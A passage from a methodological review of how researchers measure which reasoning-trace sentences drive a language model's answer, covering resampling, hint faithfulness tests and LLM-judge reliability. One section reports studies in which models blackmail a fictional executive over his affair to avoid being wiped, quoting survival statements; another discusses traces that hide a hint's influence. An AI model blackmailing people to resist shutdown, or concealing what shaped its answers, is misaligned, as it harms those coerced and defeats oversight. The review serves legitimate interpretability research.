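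Du and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may be spurious. Consequential final-answer steps are common in incorrect responses and easy to recognize. The critics also receive the correct answer, so they can tell which responses are wrong and could learn to flag the final statement in those. Scoring the critics again without final-answer steps would show how much of their success comes from this shortcut. Du and colleagues also offer a more favorable explanation, that obvious mistakes are easier to spot than the steps that lead to a solution.

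The gap also depends on the outcome measured. When Du and colleagues defined advantage by whether the answer was correct, the critics did at least as well relative to chance on correct responses as on incorrect ones. But the critics' overall scores were much lower, at 0.028–0.092 on the held-out data.

The critics were also weak beyond the smallest model's traces. Critics trained on traces from Qwen3-8B scored 0.18–0.28 over all responses, against a ceiling of 0.57. For Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, where only about 0.5% of steps are consequential, they scored 0.037–0.066 against a ceiling of about 0.3.

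Du and colleagues conclude that the text only partly encodes a step's importance. The text so far and the model's weights together determine the probability of each answer, so a reader who doesn't know how this particular model tends to continue lacks some of the information needed to judge importance. Fine-tuning on rollouts supplies some of that knowledge, which is probably why a critic built on the 1.7-billion-parameter model did far better than an untrained judge with 27 billion parameters.

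Making the critics larger helped little, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the text of correct responses may contain little more useful information. But the smallest critic started from the same network that generated the traces. If that made it better at predicting the continuations, the comparison could hide any benefit of size.

### Sentences that sway a hiring decision

In their interview study, Macar and colleagues measured the effects of individual kinds of sentence. Qwen3-8B read résumés for a mid-level IT job and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get an interview. Each résumé appeared under four names, stereotypical of a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. The researchers chose eight résumés for which the model's answer varied. On average, 46.3% of the answers were "yes".

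They generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, but sampled only one rollout from each sentence. To get usable estimates, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters by meaning, and averaged over each cluster C:

Effect(C) = mean [p(yes | trace including the sentence) − p(yes | trace before it)]

This is the average advantage toward "yes". The method is less precise about any one trace because it looks for sentences that have a similar effect across many traces.

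| Example sentence | Change in "yes", percentage points | Where it appears among the strongest effects |
|---|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." | +1.2 to +7.5 | All eight résumés, in slightly different wordings |
| "So maybe he's overqualified." | +1.0 to +1.3 | Four résumés |
| "So maybe he's too senior." | −2.7 | One résumé |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | −5.9 | One résumé |

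A reader would probably skip over the first sentence, but it has a positive effect for every résumé. Macar and colleagues think it lowers the model's standards by presenting the decision as only an interview offer. The fourth sentence reads like praise but counts against the candidate, as they found details unrelated to the job often do.

They also report that calling a candidate overqualified strongly encourages a "no". Their tables only partly support this, because "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the most positive sentences for four résumés. The model may often go on to dismiss the point. Some of the smaller effects may also be noise, and the tables give no margins of error. For one résumé, "Looking at the skills listed" lowers the rate by 1.9 points, while "Looking at his skills listed" raises it by 3.7, though apparently the same list follows both.

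The researchers then compared traces for Black women's names with traces for White men's names. Sentences that favour an interview appeared somewhat more often for the Black women (r = 0.25, p = 0.004), which matches the direction of bias in earlier studies of the same prompts. The traces almost never mention race or gender. The bias appears in how often the model brings up ordinary considerations, so a reader looking for an openly biased sentence would not find one.

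A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the names' effect to which sentences appeared. The regression didn't use rollouts, and its estimate may be too high. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts the decision almost perfectly without causing it, so such sentences could account for much of the difference between names in the regression.

### Statements of self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

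Judging which sentence mattered has more serious consequences when a trace seems to reveal a motive. Macar and colleagues adapted a test that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, in which a model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. Emails in its inbox show that an executive is about to have the model wiped and replaced, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their traces include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally take these sentences as the reason for the threat.

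The researchers tested this on four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence. They used GPT-4.1-mini to label the sentences by function and sort the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Their standard measure, the counterfactual importance from *Thought Anchors*, came out roughly equal for every kind of sentence. One problem with it is that a model may write the same idea a few sentences after the researchers remove it, so the rollouts with and without the sentence end up containing much the same content. Macar and colleagues therefore keep removing the idea until it stays away:

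1. They resample the trace from the position of the original sentence.
2. They search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, they resample again from that sentence.
4. They stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough, or when they reach a maximum number of rounds.

The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. The rollouts without the idea give a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance:

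importance++(S) = D( p(answer | nothing like S from here on) ‖ p(answer | S) )

where D is the KL divergence, as before. Statements of self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was also negligible, at about 0.001–0.003 nats. If there were only two outcomes, each about equally likely, that would be a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences that form a plan scored higher, as did those that identify the affair as leverage.

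Removing every sentence that resembles a plan to blackmail the executive comes close to preventing the model from choosing blackmail, so the high score for plans is expected and less informative than it looks. The low score for self-preservation is more surprising, because the method does not guarantee it.

Macar and colleagues also inserted statements of self-preservation into traces, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. They suggest that such statements are after-the-fact rationalizations, but they call the result a null finding and don't claim it is definitive.

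### Sampled and hand-edited sentences

An inserted sentence may have little effect because it doesn't fit the trace. Macar and colleagues call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it couldn't. Mistakes or doubts that researchers write into a trace by hand are usually off-policy.

To compare off-policy and on-policy insertions, the researchers tried to discourage blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another by inserting sentences that, for example, express doubt, raise an ethical concern, or suggest an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, or taken from the same model's traces in another context. For the on-policy version, the researchers sampled many next sentences at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning.

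Off-policy insertions mostly had almost no effect on the model's final behaviour. Sampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at random positions. The researchers attribute the difference to error correction, in which a model may ignore or overwrite text that seems out of place.

They also classified what happened in the text around each insertion, and repeated this for mathematics problems from MATH. Each cell gives the share of insertions with no effect, then the share that changed the model's plan:

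| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5%, 64.7% | 14.0%, 78.5% | 9.2%, 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1%, 64.2% | 25.7%, 70.5% | 24.2%, 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6%, 62.0% | 17.8%, 77.8% | 22.5%, 48.6% |
| Sampled in place | 11.4%, 67.4% | 7.1%, 87.4% | 32.3%, 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, sampled sentences changed the plan only about three percentage points more often than handwritten ones, so the large difference in final behaviour must come mostly from how lasting or relevant the changes were. On MATH, handwritten sentences changed the plan most often, and sampled ones most often had no effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context.

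Two other differences between the methods could contribute to the results. Sampled sentences tend to be more specific. For example, the sampled sentence "However, that's speculative" rejects the idea just before it, while one handwritten sentence is "But wait, is this really the right approach?" Researchers can also insert a handwritten doubt anywhere, but they can sample one only where the model sometimes produces one, and the outcome may be more open at those points.

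A weak effect from a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that the original step was unimportant. This is less of a problem for the blackmail result, because self-preservation statements had little effect even when the researchers sampled them in place.

### The objection from overdetermination

A sentence could also have little measured effect because something else would have produced the same result. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses this problem for experiments that disable parts of a neural network. In a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removed one rock at a time would measure no effect from either, because the other would still break the bottle.

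This could happen in the blackmail scenario, because the emails give the model two possible motives. The model is about to be wiped, and its replacement will follow a strategy that conflicts with the model's own. Suppose the model blackmails the executive 90% of the time if its trace mentions either motive, and 10% of the time if it mentions neither. If the trace mentions both, removing one leaves the rate at 90%, so each has an importance of zero, although removing both would lower the rate by 80 percentage points.

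*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines reasoning as sufficient if it is enough to produce the answer, and a step as necessary if the answer would be lost without it. Each motive in the example is sufficient but not necessary, and removing a sentence tests only for necessity. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that its own method of removing steps has this limit. If a model has several independent routes to an answer, each of its steps may look decorative even though the reasoning is genuine.

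Counterfactual++ importance addresses part of the problem by preventing the same idea from returning later, but a different idea can still have the same effect. If the model stops mentioning survival and writes about protecting the company's strategy instead, the method counts the survival idea as removed.

Du and colleagues reply, in defense of the advantage score, that a value near zero is correct for what it measures. They acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the outcome was overdetermined or that the step contributed nothing useful. Explaining why the model resorts to blackmail requires telling these apart, but finding out whether deleting or discouraging such sentences would prevent it does not.

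Mueller recommends adding a possible cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. In the example, adding the survival motive to a trace that mentions neither cause would raise the rate of blackmail from 10% to 90%. Macar and colleagues ran this kind of test with their insertions, and the lack of any clear effect counts against the objection. But the test works only if no other sufficient cause is present, and the prompt always included the emails about the wipe.

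Mueller also notes that no one had yet demonstrated overdetermination of this exact kind in large language models. Causes inside a network usually add up, so each should make some measurable difference, but that difference can be too small to notice when the outcome is already very likely. For example, adding 2 to the score that is converted into a probability raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but one of 97% only to 99.6%.

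Something like this may have happened in the blackmail traces, which the researchers selected because they ended in blackmail. If an outcome has two possibilities and neither is rare, two sets of 100 rollouts from the same point differ by about 0.01 nats on average by chance. The scores for self-preservation were several times smaller than that. Unless the researchers pooled rollouts before calculating the scores, this suggests that at many of these points nearly all the rollouts ended the same way. The higher scores for plans show that the outcome could still change, but only when the researchers prevented the model from planning, which is a much larger intervention than removing a reason.

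A motive can also matter without a sentence that states it. In an example from Macar and colleagues, the model plans to expose the affair unless the executive "cancels the wipe". This plan makes sense only if the model is trying to avoid being wiped, so the motive is implicit in a planning sentence, a kind that did affect the outcome. The researchers argue that models need to write down goals and conclusions when a task takes more computation than one forward pass allows. That is plausible for working out a plan from a long inbox, but a model may not need to write anything to favour its own survival.

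Removing every stated motive at once would test whether one substitutes for another. Rewriting the emails so that nobody plans to wipe the model, while keeping the conflict over strategy, would test the survival motive itself. If blackmail were just as common without the threat, survival would have little to do with it, whether or not the model stated that motive. If blackmail became rare, the threat would be a cause of it, and the sentences about survival could be a by-product of the threat.

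## What changes when a second model judges the same traces

The blackmail rates that Macar and colleagues report depend on how GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses. A different judge might have sorted the borderline ones differently, and the importance scores would then have changed too. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem, because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. In other studies, judges can affect the result in several places:

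| What the judge does | Example | What another judge could change |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the trace into steps | The first batch of traces in *StepWiser* | The list of places where a decision could be |
| Labels what each step does | GPT-4o's eight labels in *Thought Anchors* | Which kinds of step seem to matter |
| Classifies the outcome of each rollout | The six types of response in the blackmail scenario | The estimated probability at every step, and with it the size and place of any jump |
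| Marks the decisive step | The Qwen judges that rated each step's advantage | The location itself |
| Decides whether a trace admits using a hint | Hint tests | The share of traces that count as faithful |

Untrained judges did little better than chance at marking the decisive step, so the method works poorly even with one judge. Hint tests provide the most direct evidence of what happens when the judge changes.

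### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, they infer that the hint influenced it and look for an acknowledgment of that influence in the trace. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced traces that contain one.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) cites this figure once for hints in general and once for sycophantic hints only. Young wanted to know how much such rates depend on the classifier, the program or judge that reads the traces.

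Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, with five kinds of hint. A sycophancy hint attributes the answer to someone such as a professor, and a consistency hint presents it as the model's own earlier answer. The other three place the answer in the question's metadata, in the grading code, or in improperly obtained information. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Some switches may have had other causes, because any change to a prompt can change an answer. But every classifier received the same cases, so this can't explain why their results differ.

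Young compared three classifiers:

- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", which counts a trace as faithful if any of them matches.
- A pipeline that accepts every match from that list and sends the remaining traces to three language models, which decide by majority vote.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which gives a yes or no verdict on whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

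The three methods found 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the traces faithful, respectively. For DeepSeek-R1 the rates were 91.6%, 94.8% and 74.8%, all far above the earlier 39%, though the earlier study used a different prompt and version of the model. The pipeline's and Sonnet's rates differed by 2.6 percentage points for the model where they were closest and by 30.6 for Qwen3.5-27B.

The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67, but with only 12 models its 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

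The kind of hint makes a large difference:

| Hint | Cases | Faithful, pipeline | Faithful, Sonnet | Only the pipeline says faithful | Only Sonnet says faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

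The text-pattern rate is less certain than the other two because at least one set of Young's figures must be wrong. The results by model average to about 74%, which matches the reported total, but the results by hint average to about 82%. In the results by hint, the pipeline's language models add less than one percentage point for every kind of hint, whereas the overall rates imply that they add eight.

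### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young attributes the disagreement mainly to different definitions. Suppose a trace mentions that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and also reaches B. The text patterns label this trace faithful because it mentions the hint, while Sonnet labels it unfaithful because it presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. With metadata hints, Sonnet sometimes labels a trace faithful when the patterns don't, since it may accept a vague phrase such as "the expected format" as a reference to the hint, and no pattern matches that phrase.

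The judges may also have read different amounts of text. The pipeline cut each trace to 4,000 characters before its three language models read it, so they could have missed an admission after that point. If Sonnet received whole traces, some of the gap comes from this cut and would remain even if all the judges used the same definition.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue for a third possibility. According to Young, they show that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint experiment by Macar and colleagues gives a reason to take this seriously, because traces that never mentioned the hint still carried its influence into prompts that lacked the hint. Such a trace omits a cause of the answer, but the steps it does contain still affect the answer.

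A hint test therefore involves at least three questions: whether the trace mentions the hint, whether it presents the hint as a reason, and whether the written steps helped produce the answer. A judge can answer the first two by reading the trace, but the third requires an intervention, such as moving the text to another prompt. Reading also can't establish whether the model in the chemistry example worked out B for itself or wrote its analysis to fit the professor's suggestion. Young's evidence that the hint had an effect is the changed answer, and having a second model read the trace doesn't add to that evidence.

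### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers who use two judges often report how frequently their verdicts match. This number can be high for uninteresting reasons. Suppose two judges each answer "yes" for 90% of traces, and neither judge's answers have anything to do with the other's. They will both say yes 81% of the time and both say no 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of traces. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

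κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the verdicts were unrelated, given each judge's rate of yes verdicts. In the example both are 0.82, so κ is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had LLM judges assess the same chatbot responses in six languages. On responses about subjects such as financial advice, Command-A's verdicts on whether the chatbot had refused to answer matched 99.89% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.00. Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts matched 99.78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.67. Refusals were so rare that a handful of cases determined alpha, so Command-A's zero is weak evidence of how well it recognizes a refusal.

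The same difficulty would arise with decisive steps, which are also rare. If two judges each marked 1% of steps at random, they would agree on about 98% of all steps.

In Young's data, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 73.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.28. Kappa was lowest for sycophancy hints (0.06) and consistency hints (0.11) and highest for grader hints (0.42). Raw agreement sometimes ranks the hint types differently. It was 82.3% for unethical hints and 70.7% for metadata hints, but kappa was about the same for both (0.35 and 0.36).

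On sycophancy hints, Sonnet seems to have applied a stricter standard than the pipeline to much the same evidence. Of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet accepted, the pipeline accepted all but two. The judges agreed on 56.5% of traces, and the maximum possible was 56.7%, given how often each accepted a trace. Kappa was only 0.06, which on its own would suggest that their verdicts were almost unrelated.

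The reverse problem occurs with grader hints. The two judges disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 traces (19%), but their overall rates differ by less than three percentage points because the disagreements ran in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Comparing only the rates would make the judges look nearly interchangeable. For a claim about one trace, such as where the model decided, how often the judges disagree matters more than the difference in their rates.

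### Errors that judges share

How much a second judge's agreement confirms the first judge's answer depends on whether the two make the same errors. Suppose each judge is right on about 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time.

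Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often judges repeat each other's mistakes. They compared Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, with three language models that can reason before they answer. All four judges used written criteria to score essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already scored. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven sets with graded scales, 84 in total. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these items, or 96.0%. The expected rate if errors were independent was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer to comparable items.

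More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of these errors. When a second classifier replaced Jev, the three original models repeated 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of replies from AI assistants, the average kappa, weighted to count near misses as partial agreement, was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

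Some of these shared errors may not be errors. In the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other about 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' criteria, which would make this partly a problem of definition. Scoring a text against criteria also differs from reading a reasoning trace, so the exact rates may not carry over. But a hint test would have difficulty detecting such a problem, because Young had no human labels to compare the classifiers with.

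Votes from one judge sampled repeatedly are even less independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation ρ between the errors in repeated votes. For Qwen3 judges on an adversarial test, it was between 0.944 and 0.972. By a standard formula, n votes with correlation ρ carry as much information as

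n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent votes. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth about 1.04.

Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.463 to 0.482. This example is slightly odd because the judge was wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43. Predictions of the accuracy of such panels provide better evidence. Their median error was 0.078 when they assumed independence and 0.008 when they included the measured correlation.

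Yang and colleagues found that panels mixing judges from different companies also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how judges react to rewording, cites Kohli's finding that nine judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent votes.

Researchers sometimes use a second model to write the reference labels themselves. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied models that write a program to solve a puzzle. They wanted to know whether the trace had already solved the puzzle and whether the program then copied the answer. Google's Gemma 4 31B labelled the traces and programs, and the researchers checked it in different ways:

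| What Gemma judged | Who provided the reference label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a paragraph does the solving | A person who couldn't see Gemma's label | 103 of 110 |
| Whether the program copies the answer | A second model that couldn't see Gemma's label | 19 of 20 |
| Whether the program copies the answer, on other programs | A person who had seen Gemma's evidence | 38 of 40 |

The percentages are all close to 95%, but the labels differ in how independent they are. The second model worked blind, but its sample is small (95% interval 76% to 99%), and it may misread the same programs as Gemma for the same reasons. The person who checked the programs doesn't share Gemma's training but could have been swayed by its evidence. Only the paragraph labels avoid both problems, and they come from a single annotator.

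### What judge errors do to rates and jumps

Judges can differ in how many true cases they catch and how many false alarms they raise. Sensitivity s is the share of true cases that the judge accepts, and specificity c is the share of false cases that it rejects. If the true rate of some outcome is p, the judge will report

r = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Suppose researchers sample rollouts before and after a step and have two models judge which rollouts end in blackmail. The true blackmail rate is 20% before the step and 60% after it.

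| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Reported rate before the step | 30% | 18% |
| Reported rate after the step | 60% | 44% |
| Reported jump | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Before the step, 20 of every 100 rollouts are true cases. Judge A catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 12 of the other 80, which gives an estimate of 30%. Judge B catches 14 and wrongly flags 4, which gives 18%. Judge B's estimate is much closer to the true 20%, but only because its misses and false positives nearly cancel. After the step, judge A's estimate happens to be exactly right because its errors cancel completely.

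Both judges understate the jump. Subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

r₂ − r₁ = (p₂ − p₁)(s + c − 1)

so each judge shrinks the true jump of 0.40 by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. This factor is 0.75 for judge A and 0.65 for judge B. The difference can decide whether anyone notices the step. By Du and colleagues' calculation, two sets of 50 rollouts can reliably reveal a jump only if it is about 0.28 or larger, which judge A's reading exceeds and judge B's doesn't.

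If the error rates stay the same throughout a trace, all its jumps shrink by the same factor, and the largest jump stays at the same step. Locations defined by a threshold do move. Suppose the true probability starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.10 at each step, and the researchers look for the first step at which the reported probability exceeds one half. Judge A reports such a probability when the true probability reaches 0.50, and judge B only when it reaches 0.70, two steps later. A stricter threshold may never be met, because even if every rollout ends in blackmail, judge A reports 90% and judge B reports 70%. A rule that requires more than 98% agreement would therefore never find a point of convergence.

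If a judge's error rate changes from one step to the next, the reported rate can jump even when the true rate stays the same. Suppose a step makes the model discuss the executive's affair in more detail but leaves the true rate at 20%. If the new wording raises judge A's false alarms from 15% to 30%, the reported rate rises from 30% to 42%. A second judge that is sensitive to the same wording would seem to confirm the jump.

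With a sample of human labels, researchers can estimate s and c and work backward to the true rate:

p = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For judge A's 30%, this gives 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and c, which need human labels from both sides of the step, and it assumes those labels are right.

False alarms cause a different problem when researchers need only one positive label. Amonkar and colleagues count a trace as solving the puzzle if Gemma marks any of its paragraphs as solving. In the blind check, Gemma wrongly marked 4 of the 69 paragraphs that the human annotator had rejected. If such errors were independent, a 20-paragraph trace with no solving would still have about a 70% chance of being counted. The finding that 85% of traces contain solving doesn't depend heavily on these errors, since 71% of traces spend at least a tenth of their tokens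 on solving. But a study that located a decision at the first paragraph with a certain label would tend to place it too early, because a single false alarm could set the location.

### A judge's own noise

A single judge may also give different verdicts on the same material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its majority verdict. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51.

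The 86% compares single verdicts with a majority, while the 76% compares one majority with another. Taking a majority of 50 removes most of the random variation, so the seven disagreements mainly reflect consistent differences between the judges. Single verdicts from the two judges would probably agree less often than their majorities do. The order of the responses varied from trial to trial, so the 86% also includes any effect of order. These figures are rough because they come from only 29 questions and two judges from one company.

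Setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of verdicts outside the majority from about 14% to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Voting also helps: on average, the majority verdict from 11 trials had a 95% probability of matching the majority from all 50. But voting only recovers the judge's usual verdict, so it doesn't correct consistent mistakes.

A judge that answers consistently when a prompt is repeated can still change its answers when the prompt is reworded. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same prompt twice and then a reworded version. When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time on the identical prompt and 79.2% after rewording. Among judges that rarely changed their answers to an identical prompt, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points for coherence and 3.4 to 5.7 points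 on three tasks with only two possible answers. This suggests that yes-or-no questions are safer than rating scales for judging traces, although none of the tasks involved traces.

The subtraction can make a noisy judge look robust. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating only 67.0% of the time when the prompt was identical. That left little room for rewording to reduce agreement, which fell to 61.6%. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the result for a judge whose ratings on identical prompts match less than 90% of the time on a task.

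### Panels and adjudication

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues combine several judges from the start. Each juror reads the trace independently and lists the errors, with a step number, severity and quotation for each. In one version, another model then checks and merges the lists, with access to the trace. In the other, the jurors debate under a moderator that sees the discussion but not the problem or the trace. Wang and colleagues withheld these so that the moderator wouldn't form its own view of the errors and steer the debate toward it, but they didn't test whether this helps.

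The juries were scored on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced mathematics problems in which people have marked the wrong steps. The score combines the share of wrong steps that a judge finds with the share of correct steps that it doesn't flag. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. A jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b beat these models by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus. If the 12 points are measured from Gemini's score, the jury scored about 81.5. That is below the 83.9 that GPT-5.4 scored by itself, which the comparison leaves out.

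Three copies of one model probably help so much, even though repeated votes correlate strongly, because the jury pools findings instead of counting votes. Opus missed more than a third of the wrong steps, and Wang and colleagues report that combining jurors mostly recovers errors of this kind. Pooling works if each run overlooks different steps, even if all the runs misjudge the hardest ones. It works best on questions that can be answered from the text. A later reader can check an algebra mistake that one juror has pointed out, but can't check in the same way whether a step changed the outcome.

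Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, use a fourth model to resolve disagreements among three others. To find out why coding agents submit wrong programs after passing their own tests, they had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each read 249 failed runs and assign any number of labels per run from a written list of six kinds of failure. All three chose identical labels for 104 runs. For the other 145, GPT-6 Astra received the full material and the three verdicts without the judges' names. Its instructions prohibited a majority vote and allowed it to add labels that all three had missed.

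The judges agreed fully on 42% of runs, a strict measure because it requires them to match on the labels for all six kinds of failure. If their agreement on each kind were independent, agreeing on about 87% of individual labels would produce that figure.

This procedure is less effective at catching errors the judges share. When all three judges make the same mistake, their labels match and the run never reaches the adjudicator. Hamdi and colleagues remove the judges' names, which prevents Astra from favouring a model by name, but Astra and Sol come from the same company and may misread a run in the same way. Having people check a random sample of the 104 unanimous runs would test for shared errors.

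When Qwen3-1.7B debated the stronger GLM-5.1 in Yang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for response A, and it didn't log how often this happened. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing unreadable answers, and Yang and colleagues don't claim the improvement as an effect of debate.

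### Checking a location with a second judge

Researchers can first check a judged result by running the original judge again on the same rollouts with the same prompt. If its judgments change on 10% of them, a 12% disagreement rate with a second judge is little evidence that the two judges differ.

The second judge should then receive the same definition and the same text, without the first judge's labels or any sign of which step the researchers suspect. If the researchers deliberately use a stricter definition, they should report the two results separately. Young recommends giving a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, along with the full judge prompts. A range is more informative than a single figure, but it covers only the judges the researchers tried, and the true rate may lie outside it.

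People should read the cases on which the judges disagree. For the sycophancy hints, a few dozen would probably have been enough to show that the judges disagreed about what counts as an admission. People should also read some cases on which the judges agree, because any errors the judges share will be there. They should read both groups without seeing either judge's verdict.

To check a claim about where the model decides, researchers need both judges to classify the same rollouts at every step, not just a comparison of their overall rates. They then have to repeat the whole search for a jump or threshold with each set of verdicts. This is affordable, since Sonnet's verdicts in Young's study cost about half a cent each. At that price, judging 14,400 rollouts from a 144-sentence trace would cost around $70, though longer responses would cost more. If one judge places the largest jump at sentence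 20 and the other at sentence 24, the researchers should report both locations. They can then read the rollouts from sentences 19 to 24 that the judges classified differently, to see whether the model's behaviour changed there or one judge only reacted to a change in wording.
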